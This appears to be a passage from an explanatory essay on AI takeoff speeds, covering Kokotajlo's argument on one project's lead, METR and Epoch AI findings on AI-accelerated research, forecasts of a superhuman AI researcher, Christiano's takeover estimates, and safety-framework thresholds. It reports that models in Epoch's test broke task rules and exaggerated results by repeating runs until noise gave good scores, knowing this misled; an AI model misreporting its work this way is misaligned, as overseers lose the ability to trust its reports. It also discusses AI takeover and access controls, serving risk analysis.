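Kokotajlo started from Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He judged that, at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly a 90% chance of beating the world of 1910. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between 3 years and about 4 months, and AI companies can plausibly get that far ahead.

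The leading project could use all the public ideas and keep its own secret, so it would always have more ideas than any rival without having to out-invent everyone else. Spying might not help rivals catch up fast enough. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to build its own. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over.

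A few months later he realized that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose 10 new ideas become public each year and the leader has 30 secret ones. The leader is three years ahead, because its rivals need that long to catch up. If progress speeds up tenfold, to 100 public ideas a year, the same 30 secrets put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it needs 300 secrets, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old pace. If it discovers and hides 10 ideas of its own each year, getting from 30 to 300 will take 27 years.

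He had assumed that keeping a three-year lead would be about as easy during a takeoff as it is now, but it would be far harder. He concluded that his main argument supported almost the opposite claim, that the more widely progress is spread, the faster any one project's lead shrinks. He still believed that a slow takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, for instance if one company was doing about 30% of the important research when a takeoff lasting several years began.

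If most of a company's progress comes from its own unpublished methods, the rest of the world gets much less protection from Kokotajlo's correction. In 2026 the leading companies kept a great deal secret, including models stronger than any the public could use.

### How long the human-level period might last

These arguments assume that AI will stay near the human level for a while. The best public evidence on how fast AI is now improving is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

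The main public measurement is an index that combines scores from many tests. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the change.

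Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is the sort of hoarding Kokotajlo had in mind.

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' output, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and only the algorithms speed up, they must advance three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips for experiments. In a simple model where labour and chips matter equally,

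pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the pace with the same chips takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI is now multiplying Anthropic's research labour by about ten. Staff informally report about twelve, but such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticized the company's staff survey and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

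In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI can do original research alone. It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique, giving each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen that technique.

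Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After Epoch adjusted for that and removed gains that came from breaking the task's rules, 15% remained, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still couldn't fully match it, so models have trouble both coming up with an idea and carrying it out.

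Both models also exaggerated their success by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. This is a bad sign for the hope that AI will do our safety research. Poor results eventually reveal that a training method is worthless, but we might not notice the same problem in a safety method until it fails.

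The findings from METR and Epoch AI are compatible, since METR measured a company where people still chose many of the research directions, while Epoch measured models working without people. Together, they suggest that AI is speeding up its own development but can't yet continue it without human help.

The AI Futures Project expects that to change soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

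The forecasters got a date in the second half of 2027 by extending the recent pace of progress, and mid-2028 by extending Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up. The project's more detailed model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Most of these dates rely on data from the same company, and the forecasters name METR's report as their biggest single influence, so the dates are not fully independent of one another.

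The forecast is therefore sensitive to that report. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the forecasters use. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year, so a figure of about 1.3 would hardly have been a surprise.

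The forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such quick changes are a reason to distrust any exact date, but also not to count on a long human-level period. If AI surpasses top experts before 2028, the time between a superhuman researcher and AI that is better at nearly everything will be about a year at most.

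The danger from hacking would still matter even if the human-level period were short. Models are already very good at hacking, well before they can do every part of a researcher's job, so defenders need to prepare now whether the next stage takes one year or twenty.

### Christiano in 2018 and 2026

Christiano was the best-known advocate of the slow view. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, and it will already be changing the economy.

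He drew some comfort from this because he expected it to become obvious that AI would transform the world well before it could kill us, and he thought we would have some time to try different approaches to safety. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, accepts that we would get this warning but questions whether we would have time to experiment. It considers a mixed case in which the whole world speeds up but one project still ends up far ahead.

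In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that a takeover means AI systems with their own goals are in charge of the world, as people are now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

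Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the risk over three years at nearly 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). He also said in an interview that there was a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (introduced in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The 10% figure suggests he thinks such an AI would probably not take over within the year.

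His warning is about superintelligent systems rather than human-level AI, but it weakens his earlier reassurance. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years, so a takeover within three years would happen before such a doubling was complete. He was right that AI would become obviously important before it became overwhelmingly powerful, but people may have much less time between the two than he once hoped.

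### Thresholds for skills and copies

If the danger depends on particular skills and on the number of copies, a safety rule triggered by "human-level" AI or an intelligence explosion will often apply too late. Developers need separate thresholds for skills such as hacking, and they need to know what an attack costs. Suppose one model breaks into a certain kind of network 90% of the time at $1,000 an attempt, and another succeeds 30% of the time at $10. With a million dollars, an attacker could get into about 900 networks with the first model and 30,000 with the second, but a threshold based only on success rates would flag the first as more dangerous.

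AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do when its models reach certain abilities, cover part of this. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had separate tiers for hacking. A model reached the top tier, "Critical", if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. That test did not include how many copies an attacker could afford. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework came closer, because one of its thresholds was a tenfold reduction in the cost of a high-impact cyberattack. Anthropic's policy at that time had no formal threshold for hacking and listed it as a subject for further study.

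A company may still release a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its "Critical" rating, relying on safeguards to stop it from helping attackers.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra, under the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. She thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

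That may have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. During a delay from mid-July to November, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow by nearly 80% at the rate AISI estimated in February. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so later thresholds may be even easier to miss.

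Limits on access can reduce the number of dangerous copies. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can notice when a new customer starts 10,000 sessions, ask who the customer is and shut the sessions down. It can also let trusted defenders use the model first. It loses this control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Christiano wants the leading companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets, partly because slowing down would achieve little if a rival state could steal the model and continue. Good security therefore keeps copies away from attackers and makes a deliberate slowdown possible.

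A developer's framework can't do much about recovery, because the hospital that loses its records is not the developer's customer. Governments and the operators of essential services have to prepare for it. A hospital can practise running for a week on paper, and a power company can keep enough trained staff to operate its substations by hand. Such preparations take years to spread through a country, so they benefit most from a slow takeoff. They also help if the attacker is a person using an old model, or if the cause is another faulty update rather than an attack.
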